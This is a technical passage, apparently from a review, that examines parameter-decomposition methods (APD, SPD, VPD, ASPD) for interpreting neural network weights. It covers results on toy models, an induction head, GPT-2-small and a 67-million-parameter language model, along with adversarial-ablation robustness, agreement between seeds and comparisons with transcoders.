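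With one neuron per function, the network could compute only 50 of the 100 functions. The trained network did better, apparently by using several neurons for each function and each neuron for several functions. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation.

APD started with 130 components because some always die during training, meaning that no input activates them any more. It learned a component for each of the 100 functions. A neuron's contribution to a function was measured by multiplying how strongly it reads the input feature by how strongly it writes to the corresponding output. By this measure, the components used the same neurons as the target model, though with smaller contributions.

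They also ran an ablation test on an input with only feature 42 active, repeatedly removing a random half of the components. The output barely changed as long as the component for feature 42 remained, but it changed a lot when that component was removed. The same pattern held on average for inputs drawn from the training distribution.

Braun and colleagues also found that some components were flawed because they held part of a second function as well as their own. When a run removed such a component, the error was high on inputs that needed the second function, even if the run kept all the components supposedly responsible for the input. The errors therefore fell into two groups, since removing a random half would remove any given component about half the time. These mixed components met the weight-sum constraint as well as components with one function each would have.

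This kind of test later became part of the method. Bushnaq and colleagues had used an early version of the random-ablation loss only for validation, and they credit Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the APD paper, with suggesting that they train on it.

SPD split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per function, and did not produce mixed components. Its neuron contributions also matched the target model much more closely than APD's. Part of that improvement comes from how the researchers measured the contributions. For APD, they multiplied a component's own input weights by its own output weights, so a component that held 90 percent of each would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For SPD, they combined each input subcomponent with the whole output matrix, so shrinkage could lower the score only once.

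The number 100 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix for this network. SPD could have found fewer than 100, but not more.

### One output matrix, two answers

The two methods decomposed the output matrix, which maps the neurons' outputs back to the 1,000-dimensional space, differently. APD divided it among about 100 components, roughly one per feature. SPD used 50 subcomponents that became important together, even when the input had only one active feature. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these subcomponents as a single component of rank 50, which is the entire output matrix.

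Both answers are compatible with the same sum. For example, suppose a smaller matrix with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) connects two neurons to three outputs. We can treat the matrix as one component or split it into three, one for each row. If the first feature activates only the first neuron, at a strength of 1, the whole matrix gives the outputs (1, 0, 0.5), where the 0.5 is interference with the third feature. The component for the first row alone gives (1, 0, 0).

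If the interference counts as noise, one row is enough, and we can reasonably say that each feature has its own output mechanism. If the decomposition has to reproduce the interference, we also need the third row. With 100 outputs and only 50 neurons, almost every row could be needed for every input, and 50 subcomponents that cover the whole matrix would be the shorter description. Braun and colleagues thought it desirable for a component to filter out interference from other features, which may partly explain the disagreement.

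Bushnaq and colleagues had not been sure beforehand whether APD's answer or SPD's was right. They now think APD's was wrong because of a badly chosen k, the average number of components APD selects per input. They point out that SPD reproduces the computation more cleanly, and that its answer fits a theory of computation in superposition that was unpublished at the time. But they don't report rerunning APD with a better k, which would have tested their explanation directly.

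SPD's own answer depended on the weight of the minimality penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues tried several values and gave the network inputs with a single feature set to 0.75:

| Penalty weight | Matrix that feeds the neurons | Output matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Many subcomponents important for one feature | – |
| About right | One subcomponent important for each feature | 50 subcomponents, all important together |
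| Too high | Importances well below 1 | Roughly one subcomponent per feature |

At the highest values, SPD thus gave an answer similar to APD's. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this a poor decomposition because the importances had shrunk far below 1 and the output error was high, so the similarity may not support APD.

A researcher who didn't know the right answer could still tell from this error that the penalty is too high. A penalty that is too low would be harder to recognize, because the output is accurate and the only sign is that each input needs many subcomponents, which might be a real property of the network.

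### What the network computes

The expected mechanisms depend on a theory of how the network works, and the theory for compressed computation may be wrong. Braun and colleagues already suspected that the network depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, and they chose the name "compressed computation" to avoid confusion.

Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues, supervised by Heimersheim, followed up in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) by examining the residual connection. The features' 100 random directions are not quite perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, two such directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the residual connection adds a few percent of every other active feature to each output. The neurons can improve the network's score by cancelling this mixture as well as by computing ReLUs.

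Bhagat and colleagues separated the two tasks and varied the amount of mixing. The network's advantage over one that represents only 50 functions grew with the mixing and vanished without it. They conclude that the advantage comes from the mixing, not from computing 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons.

This weakens the comparison with known mechanisms, because agreement with the researchers' expectations is less reassuring if they were wrong about what the network computes. It doesn't invalidate the decompositions, since APD and SPD are supposed to describe whatever a network does.

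The result for the matrix that feeds the neurons stands despite this objection, but only because it provides little information about the neurons. A hundred random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space are linearly independent, so for any matrix that reads from that space, there are 100 rank-one matrices that each respond to exactly one feature and together do the same thing on every possible input. SPD deserves credit for finding the features' directions without being told them, but the matrix could have been split this way whatever the neurons did with the results. The output matrix would have been more informative about shared neurons, but the right answer for that matrix was uncertain from the start.

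### Mechanisms that span layers

Real networks may spread a mechanism over several layers. To imitate this, Braun and colleagues divided the 50 neurons between two layers of 25 and trained the network on the same task. Each function then used neurons in both layers.

APD, this time with 200 components, again found components that matched single functions and contained weights from both layers. The result had more flaws than with one layer, in particular more components that handled two functions. Bushnaq and colleagues report that APD struggled with networks of more than two layers because it was sensitive to its settings.

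SPD handled both this network and a three-layer version with 102 features and 51 neurons. In each layer, it found one input subcomponent per feature. The output subcomponents again formed a single component, with rank 50 in the two-layer network and 51 in the three-layer one. These runs had 400 and 500 subcomponents per matrix, so the counts of 100 and 102 are much better evidence than the count of 100 in the one-layer network, where SPD had no spare subcomponents.

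The researchers joined the pieces from different layers into mechanisms themselves. This was easy because they could activate one feature at a time and see which pieces became important. The results therefore show that SPD finds the parts of a mechanism that spans layers, but they don't show that it could assemble those parts in a network whose features are unknown.

In the two-layer network, but not in those with one or three layers, the subcomponents' neuron contributions were systematically a little larger than the target model's. Bushnaq and colleagues say they do not understand the cause, though they suspect poor settings. If the sums are accurate, other subcomponents must be cancelling the excess, so the weight-sum constraint would not reveal the problem.

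The other problem is that the results for both networks varied with the random seed, which the researchers tentatively attribute to unlucky starting values. Such variation is easy to notice here because the right answer is known, but in other networks it would be hard to tell which seed gave the right result.

### How much this says about larger networks

These experiments show most clearly that SPD is easier to train than APD. SPD decomposed the networks that APD could, with fewer errors and less tuning, and several that APD could not. But these experiments had advantages that experiments on a language model would not have.

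One is that the researchers could adjust the settings until the expected mechanisms appeared. They changed several between networks:

| Network | Subcomponents per matrix | Hidden neurons in each importance predictor | Penalty weight | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 100 | 16 | 0.00001 | 30,000 |
| Two layers | 400 | 16 | 0.00001 | 50,000 |
| Three layers | 500 | 128 | 0.000005 | 200,000 |

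The three-layer run converged after about 70,000 steps. The penalty weight for the model with five features in two dimensions was 0.003, but the exponent was different, so the values are not directly comparable. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend using known mechanisms to choose the settings for other networks too. In a language model, for example, the matrix that converts tokens into activations should have one mechanism for each token in the vocabulary. This is good advice for calibration, but if a researcher chooses settings because they recover a mechanism, recovering it is no longer an independent test of the method.

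The inputs were also unusually simple. The average number of active features per input was 0.25 in the smallest model, two in the version with 40 features, and about one in the networks that compute ReLUs. VPD's language model uses about 205 subcomponents per token, which leaves far more room for interference and for effects that cancel. The one-layer network is also much smaller, with 100,000 weights in its two matrices compared with the 28 million that VPD decomposed.

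In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that no application of SPD had measured how well the output is preserved under adversarial ablation. So even for the toy models, the evidence that unneeded subcomponents can be removed in any combination comes from random masks. Random masks turned out to be too weak a test for a language model. They may have been sufficient for such small networks, but the SPD experiments don't establish that.

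### An induction head

In November 2025, Christensen and Smith applied SPD to a small transformer, a step closer to language models. It has two layers, with one attention head per layer and no MLP layers. The transformer sees a sequence of 64 tokens. A special token appears once at a random place and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed its first appearance. For example, if the special token is an asterisk, the answer after "A B * C D *" is "C".

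The expected mechanism, an induction head, has two steps. In the first layer, "C" attends to the asterisk before it and records that it follows an asterisk. In the second layer, the final asterisk attends to the token with that record and copies that token's identity.

SPD's original predictor uses only the activations at one position, so for this task Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer that lets the predictor take the other positions into account.

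With 100 subcomponents available for each matrix, SPD used only one in each of the three first-layer matrices and in the second layer's query and key matrices. These five subcomponents were important almost exclusively at the tokens where the two-step explanation requires them. The second layer's value matrix, which carries the identity of the token to copy, used 11. Christensen and Smith think this is because the model has to distinguish 128 possible tokens, which takes more than one direction.

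The researchers also tested what one subcomponent does. The first layer's key subcomponent seems to match each token with the position after it, which lets a token attend to its predecessor. When the researchers withheld the position information from the query at "C", its attention to the asterisk fell from 1.0 to 0.094. This explains how two subcomponents work together, which is more than a list of active subcomponents would show.

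The summed weights and the output can closely match the original network even when a step in between does not. The mean squared error in the weights was only 0.000000003, and the error in the output was 0.0001. But the first layer's attention pattern differed substantially from the original, with a KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer.

A likely explanation is that in the original model, every token attends to its predecessor, whether or not this helps the answer. The decomposition keeps the necessary query subcomponent only at "C", and a head whose query is zero spreads its attention evenly. The difference would then be harmless, since training was based only on the prediction at the last token. But the reported divergence doesn't separate the positions that matter from the others, so it can't confirm this.

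### Two sentences in GPT-2-small

Christensen and Smith also applied SPD to GPT-2-small, a language model whose mechanisms nobody knows completely. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe this as a decomposition of a single layer, but Christensen and Smith describe replacing several layers at a time and compare the size of the result with the whole model. Their data consisted of only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf".

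SPD found 96 active subcomponents for the two sentences together. In the neurons of the first layer, two subcomponents responded only to parts of Kobe Bryant's name and one only to "Woods". The researchers then removed the part of the original model's weight matrix that reads from and writes to the same directions as one of these subcomponents. This made the model much less likely to predict the correct sport and left a set of 100 other facts largely unaffected. For Bryant, the effect was greatest when they removed one direction for the first name and one for the last.

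The edit affected only one direction of the association. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. This is good evidence that the subcomponents used in the edit correspond to something real in the original weights, because the edit removes only what the original matrix contains along the directions of those subcomponents. It does not show that the other subcomponents are equally meaningful.

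The experiment also produced an example of the loophole in the weight-sum constraint. Processing two sentences uses only a small part of GPT-2-small, which leaves most of the subcomponents free. Christensen and Smith report that the decomposition could "cheat" by building new mechanisms out of these and giving everything else an importance of zero. It often kept many subcomponents active in the last layer, which let it do without most of the earlier ones. In an extreme case, a few rank-one subcomponents in the last layer could produce the word "golf" without any of the steps the real model uses.

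The penalty on errors in the sum did not prevent this, even though its coefficient in their GPT-2 settings was 1,000,000, compared with 0.05 for the minimality penalty. Invented pieces can still satisfy the constraint if other unneeded pieces cancel them out. Christensen and Smith instead added losses computed with only a random selection of layers replaced. An invented mechanism then can't rely on its counterparts in other layers, and it may clash with the original weights. They also expect larger datasets to reduce the problem, because a piece that always writes "golf" would cause large errors on other texts.

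Christensen and Smith say that these losses severely reduce the room for cheating. They report the error in the weights and in the output for the induction model, but neither for GPT-2-small. They describe their evaluation as qualitative and note that the true mechanisms are difficult to establish even for a small transformer. Cao and colleagues later used a different method to decompose all 72 of GPT-2-small's weight matrices together.

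## Results on a 67-million-parameter language model

The experiment with GPT-2-small used only two sentences, so most of the model went unused. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their own smaller language model and applied VPD to it on ordinary text. They had no known mechanisms to check the decomposition against, so they had to judge it mainly by how well the model's output was preserved under ablation and how closely separate runs agreed.

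### The model and its subcomponents

The target model is a standard four-layer transformer. It learned to predict the next token by training on about 52 billion tokens from a subset of the Pile, a large public collection of texts. Each layer has four 768 × 768 attention matrices and two MLP matrices that connect 768 activations to 3,072 neurons and back. VPD decomposed these 24 matrices, which hold 28.3 million weights, but not the matrix that converts between tokens and activations.

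The decomposition took 400,000 training steps on about 13 billion tokens. It began with a 400-step warm-up that only brought the sum of the subcomponents closer to the weights. VPD then trained the subcomponents and the predictor of causal importance together.

Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as alive if its causal importance averages more than one in a million. By this definition, about a quarter of the subcomponents are alive:

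| Layer | Subcomponents | Alive | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

The capacity test used a different criterion for counting subcomponents as live, so it found between 6,500 and 7,000 in the same run. The low figures for the second layer could mean that this layer does less varied work, but it is also the layer with unusually many interactions between subcomponents, which the researchers took as a possible sign of a bad decomposition.

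An average token position uses 205 subcomponents, or 2.1 percent of those alive. These hold at most 790,000 numbers, less than 3 percent of the 28.3 million in the decomposed matrices. The full set of subcomponents holds about 121 million. VPD therefore gives a short description of what the model uses on one input, but not of the model as a whole.

### Weights that no explanation uses

At the end of training, the mean squared size of the entries of Δ (the part of the weights that the subcomponents miss) was 0.0000024, so a typical entry was about 0.0015. VPD multiplied this penalty by 10 million, so it contributed about 24 to a total training loss of 24.62. This large share is not necessarily a concern, because a penalty affects training through its gradient rather than its size. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the exact multiplier mattered little. They recommend raising it until removing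 Δ hardly changes the model's output.

In some matrices, the subcomponents probably couldn't have matched the weights exactly. VPD gave each query and key matrix 512 rank-one subcomponents, whose sum has a rank of at most 512. If a 768 × 768 query matrix has full rank, as trained matrices usually do, its Δ must have a rank of at least 256.

A small Δ also doesn't mean that the explanations cover most of the weights. In the second layer's query matrix, only 15 of the 512 subcomponents are alive. Their sum has rank at most 15, so if the matrix has full rank, most of its directions must lie in the 497 dead subcomponents and in Δ.

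For an explanation, a dead subcomponent is practically the same as Δ, since both have an importance at or near zero and the ablation tests may remove either on almost any input. But the penalty applies only to Δ, so moving leftover weights from Δ into a dead subcomponent lowers the penalty without adding anything to an explanation. The size of Δ is therefore a poor measure of residue in the weights, if residue includes everything that explanations leave out. A better measure would compare the original matrices with the sum of the live subcomponents alone.

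### What the model loses with fewer weights

Some of the unused weights may have no effect on the output. To find out how much they matter, Bushnaq and colleagues measured the model's loss under different rules for choosing masks. Every row except the first leaves out Δ.

| Subcomponents in use | Cross-entropy loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
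| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, with importances as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A loss of 2.71 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 6.7 percent, as a geometric mean over all tokens. At a loss of 2.94, the probability is about 5.3 percent.

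Removing Δ accounts for only 0.01 of the increase in loss. Most of the rest comes from removing subcomponents that VPD classifies as unneeded. These subcomponents are already in the sum, so making the sum more accurate would not add them to the explanation.

The table doesn't separate dead subcomponents from live ones that a particular input doesn't need. If most of the loss comes from removing the dead ones, VPD's explanations always leave out something the network uses. If it comes from removing live ones, the predictor may select too few of them on each input. Running the model with all the live subcomponents at full strength and the dead ones removed would distinguish these cases.

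With random masks, an unneeded subcomponent keeps half its strength on average, and the loss is roughly halfway between the rows for all subcomponents and for needed ones only. Cross-entropy understates the change because it compares predictions with the actual next token, not with the target model's predictions. Under random masks, the KL divergence from the target model was 0.24, while the loss in the table rose by only 0.13, even though the KL test masked only some of the matrices at a time.

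Pretraining compute recovered is the share of its training that the target model needed to reach a given loss. For example, 11.8 percent means that the target model reached that loss after about 11,800 of its 100,000 training steps. Running only the needed subcomponents raises the loss by less than a tenth, but leaves most of the pretraining compute unrecovered.

The two impressions differ because the loss falls quickly at first and then very slowly. The last 17.6 percent of the compute lowered the target model's loss by only about 0.01, so even a tiny error corresponds to a large share of the compute. By the end of training, the model had seen nearly 800 tokens per parameter. If training had stopped earlier, the same error would probably have corresponded to a smaller share.

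This makes models difficult to compare. Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other published figure, 10 percent for a version of GPT-4 in which a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features replaces a single layer. They consider VPD's 8 to 27 percent favorable because VPD decomposed the whole model. But they caution that the comparison assumes both target models were trained with similar compute efficiency, which may not be true.

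The decomposed model can also differ from the original in its intermediate activations. VPD doesn't train these to match, and under random masks their mean squared error was 0.41. When Bushnaq and colleagues added this error to the training loss, the error fell only to 0.33. They don't aim for a perfect match, because some of the activations are interference that doesn't matter for the output.

### Ablations that break the model

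The losses in the table come from fixed or random masks. Bushnaq and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they searched for the permitted masks that change the output most. For comparison, they report that setting all the target model's weight matrices to zero gives a KL divergence of about 67.2.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the target model | Share of the value for zeroed matrices |
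|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 1% |
| 40 | 1.35 | 2% |
| 80 | 3.84 | 6% |
| 160 | 25.3 | 38% |
| 320 | 40.2 | 60% |

After 20 steps, the output is noticeably worse but still usable. Bushnaq and colleagues were surprised that the text generated under such masks was not complete nonsense. After 160 steps, the model does worse than if it gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability. Equal probabilities would give a divergence from the target model's predictions of at most 10.8, and higher values mean that the model confidently predicts the wrong tokens.

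These failures occur even though the tests remove only parts that VPD allows them to remove. Removing all the unneeded subcomponents raises the loss by about 0.2, but removing a particular selection of them destroys the output. Many of them must therefore have large effects that mostly offset one another when all are present or all are absent. An importance of zero fairly describes the whole unneeded set on a typical input, but it doesn't mean that every member is safe to remove.

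Harmless interference is unlikely to explain all of this. The search used one r value, which determines how much of the removable part remains, for each subcomponent and each Δ. It had to damage predictions at 65,536 token positions with the same 38,936 values, rather than choosing separate values for each token. A long search might still exploit peculiarities of one batch. Applying the same r values to new texts would show how far the damage carries over.

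Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and expect that a better search could improve it considerably. The training adversary appears to have been too weak. Its masks produced a divergence of 0.57 at the end of training, whereas a new search during evaluation reached 0.93. The gap is partly because training masked only a random selection of matrices at each step.

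Even this weak adversary helped, mainly in tests that removed most of the unneeded weights, likely because random masks almost never remove that many. At a typical position, about 9,800 live subcomponents are unneeded, and the average of that many independent random r values is almost always between 0.49 and 0.51. Training with random masks therefore tests the model with about half of the unneeded weights in place, while an explanation leaves all of them out.

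### Agreement between random seeds

If a network has one correct set of mechanisms, different runs of the same method should find it. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with five random seeds. For each subcomponent in one run, they found the most similar one in another run, then averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs.

| Items compared | VPD | VPD before training |
|---|---|---|
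| Write directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Read directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Components (groups of subcomponents) | 0.32 | – |

The figure for whole subcomponents is lower because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. All the figures are well above chance, but a typical subcomponent has no close counterpart in another run.

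When the researchers trained transcoders in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's activations, agreement was 0.81 for transcoders that each replace one layer and 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders. Agreement fell to 0.44 and 0.35, respectively, when they trained the transcoders on the model's final output, as VPD does. This suggests that VPD's low agreement has more to do with training on the final output than with decomposing weights.

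In every run, the components and Δ add up to exactly the same weights, but neither the weight-sum constraint nor the other losses led the runs to the same decomposition.

Some disagreement would be harmless, because the sum of subcomponents that always act together can be divided among them in many ways. If most of the disagreement were of this kind, grouping the subcomponents should have removed it, but grouping raised the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. The researchers hadn't tuned the grouping carefully, so better groups might agree more.

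Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much weight to give these results. They suggest that a network may have a range of equally good, mechanistically faithful decompositions, because neural networks can typically implement the same solution in many ways. The runs may also differ because each decomposition is wrong in a different way, since none is very robust to adversarial ablation. Comparing seeds again after improving the adversary would help to decide between these explanations.

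### What individual subcomponents do

Many subcomponents seem to have a recognizable role. In the second layer's attention, one query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be", and one key subcomponent responds to "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is".

Attention is a good place to see how such pieces combine. For a given attention head, let x be the activations at the current token and y those at an earlier one. If query subcomponent c reads direction v_c and writes u_c, and key subcomponent k reads v_k and writes u_k, the score that determines how much attention the earlier token gets is, apart from a constant factor,

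Σ (v_c·x) (u_c·R u_k) (v_k·y)

The sum runs over all pairs of query and key subcomponents, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance, so researchers can calculate how a pair behaves at each distance without running the model.

Because of the weight-sum constraint, if the pairs include Δ, their terms add up to exactly the original score, and each term is a simple product. Unlike an attribution graph, this decomposition includes the function that combines the parts. It covers only the score, not what the model later does with the information that attention moves.

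One pair produces much of the model's attention to recent tokens. Its middle factor is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed this pair's query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing other query subcomponents barely changed it. The pair works across several attention heads, which shows that VPD can find mechanisms that aren't confined to a single head.

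The query subcomponent of this pair is important on 96.7 percent of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8 percent, so both are part of nearly every explanation. VPD therefore does not depend on every mechanism being rare.

Other subcomponents are harder to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model write short labels for 10,000 subcomponents, using up to 30 examples of each. Some labels are specific, such as one for closing brackets in code and mathematics. For other subcomponents, the labeling model wrote that there was no clear pattern or that the subcomponent was active on most tokens. Its labels for two query subcomponents also left out that both respond mainly to the tokens just after the start of a text.

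### Prospects for larger models

The researchers behind VPD think it is more or less ready for models that people care about. In the online discussion, one reader doubted that a method relying on sparsity would suit the most important circuits. The reader's example was a circuit for deception, which might be active on perhaps one token in 10,000 at first, but far more often if later training made the model deceptive. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find mechanisms active on almost every token, as the attention pair shows. He conceded that it would struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if they were all active on every token.

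This difficulty arises because the ablation tests never remove a subcomponent with an importance of 1. If two mechanisms are needed on every input, the tests never vary either, so they can't show how to separate them. The weight-sum constraint doesn't help, because it fixes only their total.

VPD's frequency penalty also penalizes each use of a common mechanism more heavily. A training batch has 32,768 token positions. With the main run's settings, the penalty per use is about three times as large for a subcomponent that is important at nearly all of them as for one that is important at ten. VPD kept the attention pair despite this penalty, but it might not keep less influential mechanisms.

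VPD has few chances to learn very rare circuits. A circuit that is active on one token in 10,000 appears about three times per batch, while one that is active on one token in 10 million appears about once in 300 batches. The rarer circuit's average importance would be at most 0.0000001, so Bushnaq and colleagues would count it as dead even if VPD had found it. Leaving it out would also have almost no effect on the average loss, so a good reconstruction score is little evidence that VPD has captured behavior that is both rare and important.

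Broader data may make decomposition harder too. Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed a two-layer model they trained on simple stories, and found that its subcomponents and attribution graphs were cleaner than those of the four-layer model. The two models differ in both size and data, so the comparison doesn't show which made the difference.

Their paper is more cautious about scaling than their view that the method is nearly ready would suggest. It predicts that parameter decomposition will need further improvement as researchers apply it to larger models and discover new problems. Six settings usually need adjusting for each new model, especially the minimality penalty and the learning rates for the decomposition and the adversary. Larger models will probably also need a larger predictor of causal importance, and deeper ones may need more adversarial steps. Each trial would then take more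 compute, and researchers would have no known mechanisms to compare the result with.

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) write that decomposing large models is expensive and risky because it needs so much compute. They instead recover only the components that process chosen inputs and use one high-rank component to handle everything else. From a four-layer transformer, they extracted a smaller model that handles only CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. This took about 7 percent of the compute used for that transformer's published decomposition. In a 12-layer transformer, they removed and rewired memorized sequences with negligible effects on other inputs.

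This is encouraging for narrow investigations, but it does not show that VPD can decompose a whole 12-layer model. Both the catch-all component and Δ can have a high rank, and nobody has explained what either computes. But the model needs the catch-all component for all the inputs that the researchers did not choose, whereas VPD treats Δ as unneeded everywhere.

Other people have begun to use the published VPD decomposition. *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, fine-tuned the 67-million-parameter model by changing selected subcomponents. Performance improved after it switched to a single subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. This is modest evidence that the label was useful, but it comes from the same decomposition and doesn't test whether another run would find that subcomponent. Vigouroux and Sharkey's results are not an independent replication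 either, since Sharkey is also a co-author of VPD.

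## Comparisons with methods that relax or drop the weight-sum constraint

The most direct way to find out what the weight-sum constraint contributes would be to train the same method with and without it, but researchers have rarely done this. Most published comparisons are between VPD and a different method, so the training objective, the way of selecting components and often the amount of data change along with the constraint.

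### VPD and transcoders on the same model

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders on their four-layer language model. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the cross-entropy loss rose. They tested both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders, which used an average of 8, 16, 32 or 64 features at a time.

Transcoder features and VPD subcomponents are different kinds of object, so the researchers counted them in three ways:

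- Active pieces per module, meaning features in a transcoder or subcomponents in a weight matrix.
- Active pieces per MLP output. VPD decomposes two matrices in each MLP, so both count, and a cross-layer feature counts at every layer it writes to.
- Active parameters, the total of all the numbers in the active pieces.

The last count is the least favorable to VPD. A feature that replaces part of one layer reads 768 activations and writes 768, so it holds 1,536 numbers, while a VPD subcomponent in an MLP holds 3,840. A cross-layer feature in the first layer also holds 3,840, because it has one read direction and four write directions.

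VPD lost less accuracy at a given sparsity by all three counts. But the transcoders had been trained to reproduce each layer's activations, whereas VPD had been trained to preserve the model's final output, which is closer to what the comparison measured. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the final output, in several variants that differed in whether each transcoder received the original activations or the errors of the earlier ones. VPD's advantage then disappeared. VPD still held up better when the test differed from the training objective, while the transcoders overfitted to their training objective.

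The constraint was the same in both comparisons, so it can't explain a lead that disappeared when the transcoders' objective changed. VPD's robustness may come from its ablations, which test the subcomponents in many partly replaced versions of the model. VPD was also trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for each transcoder.

### A decomposition built from activation features

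Cao and colleagues drop the constraint altogether. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), approximates the output of a weight matrix W on an input x as

ŷ = Σ g_c (v_c·x) u_c

where u_c and v_c are the write and read directions of subcomponent c, and the gate g_c is either 0 or 1. A sparse autoencoder, which ASPD trains at the same time, controls the gates. It decomposes the model's residual stream, the running total of activations that the layers read from and add to. When its feature c is active, subcomponent c switches on. Every subcomponent therefore comes with a feature that helps to show what it reads or writes.

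Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the true output Wx, together with the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Neither term restricts the sum of the subcomponents. For example, in the split of the 2×2 identity matrix into components for four input directions, ASPD could omit the fifth component, which corrects the sum, because only one gate needs to be open at a time.

Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD and a single-matrix transcoder on one MLP matrix in GPT-2-small, one MLP matrix in Gemma-2-2B and one attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. They show that the transcoder is a special case of their formula in which the same vector sets the gate and serves as the read direction. They trained each method on 2 billion tokens, with a target of 32 active subcomponents per token for ASPD and the transcoder.

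Their main measures are:

- Interpretability. A language model sees four texts on which a subcomponent is active and one from another subcomponent, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing gives a score of 0.2.
- Meaning match. A separate autoencoder decomposes the matrix's output. A language model rates whether a subcomponent and the feature it most affects respond to similar texts, on a scale from 1 to 3. The score is the difference from random pairs, so 0 is chance.
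- Edit localization. The researchers delete selected subcomponents from the original matrix and measure what share of the resulting change falls on the features they meant to change. They then divide this share by the share for randomly chosen subcomponents.

They also checked how much the subcomponents' active tokens overlap, since a decomposition could score well on interpretability by repeating one clear pattern.

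ASPD scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57 for interpretability on the three models, compared with 0.37, 0.20 and 0.22 for VPD. Its edits to single features were 2.7 to 6.7 times as localized as random ones, while VPD's were no better than random. But ASPD's best localization for single features was still only 0.053, so about 95 percent of the change fell on features other than the target.

These measures provide little information about residue, because a decomposition could miss much of a matrix's output and still have subcomponents with clear patterns. The editing test comes closest to checking whether the subcomponents are really in the weights, because it subtracts them from the original matrix. ASPD does fairly well on this test without the weight-sum constraint, which suggests that fitting the matrix's outputs on real text can be enough to find subcomponents worth subtracting.

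A decomposition of all 72 matrices of GPT-2-small supports the same conclusion. The researchers studied the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for which earlier work had identified the attention heads that lead the model to predict "Mary". One of these heads helps stop later heads from copying the repeated name. Deleting one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent from this head's original weights substantially weakened the attention pattern responsible for this. The decomposition was less precise in another head, where a component responded to any token after a name, although the task depends on the token after "John".

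### Adding and removing the weight-sum term

Cao and colleagues also ran tests that come much closer to isolating the constraint. They added a penalty on the weight-sum error to their single-matrix transcoder, and removed that penalty from a modified version of VPD. The modified version also had to reproduce the matrix's output directly, and it adjusted its sparsity penalty automatically. They did not remove the weight-sum penalty from plain VPD.

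| Measure | Model | Transcoder | Transcoder with weight-sum term | Modified VPD | Modified VPD without weight-sum term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | GPT-2-small | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Meaning match | GPT-2-small | 0.94 | 1.14 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.07 | −0.06 |
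| | Qwen-3-8B | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Localization relative to random edits, one target feature | GPT-2-small | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 4.3 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The term made the transcoder less interpretable on all three models, most clearly on Qwen-3-8B, probably because the subcomponents then have to account for parts of the matrix that matter little on real text. The results for meaning match are mixed, with uncertainties of about ±0.15.

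On GPT-2-small, adding the weight-sum term hardly changed the localization of edits, which went from 0.049 to 0.046. The ratio of this score to that of random edits fell from 3.0 to 1.6, but this must be mainly because random edits became more localized, from roughly 0.016 to 0.029. The same happened on Gemma-2-2B. The claim that the term noticeably damages the transcoder on every metric is therefore too strong for editing.

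Removing the weight-sum term from VPD made no consistent difference to interpretability or meaning match. On Gemma-2-2B, however, it reduced VPD's already low localization score for edits from 0.006 to below 0.0005. This would be expected if the subcomponents no longer described anything in the matrix, but it is a single result from a decomposition that edited worse than random even with the term.

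None of these runs compares an exact sum with an inexact one. The transcoder has no Δ-component, so the added penalty only brings its sum closer to the original weights. VPD has a Δ-component, and if the run without the penalty kept it in the ablation tests, as Cao and colleagues' definition of VPD implies, the sum was still exact. In that case, the run tested what happens when there is no limit on how much of the weight matrix is left in Δ.

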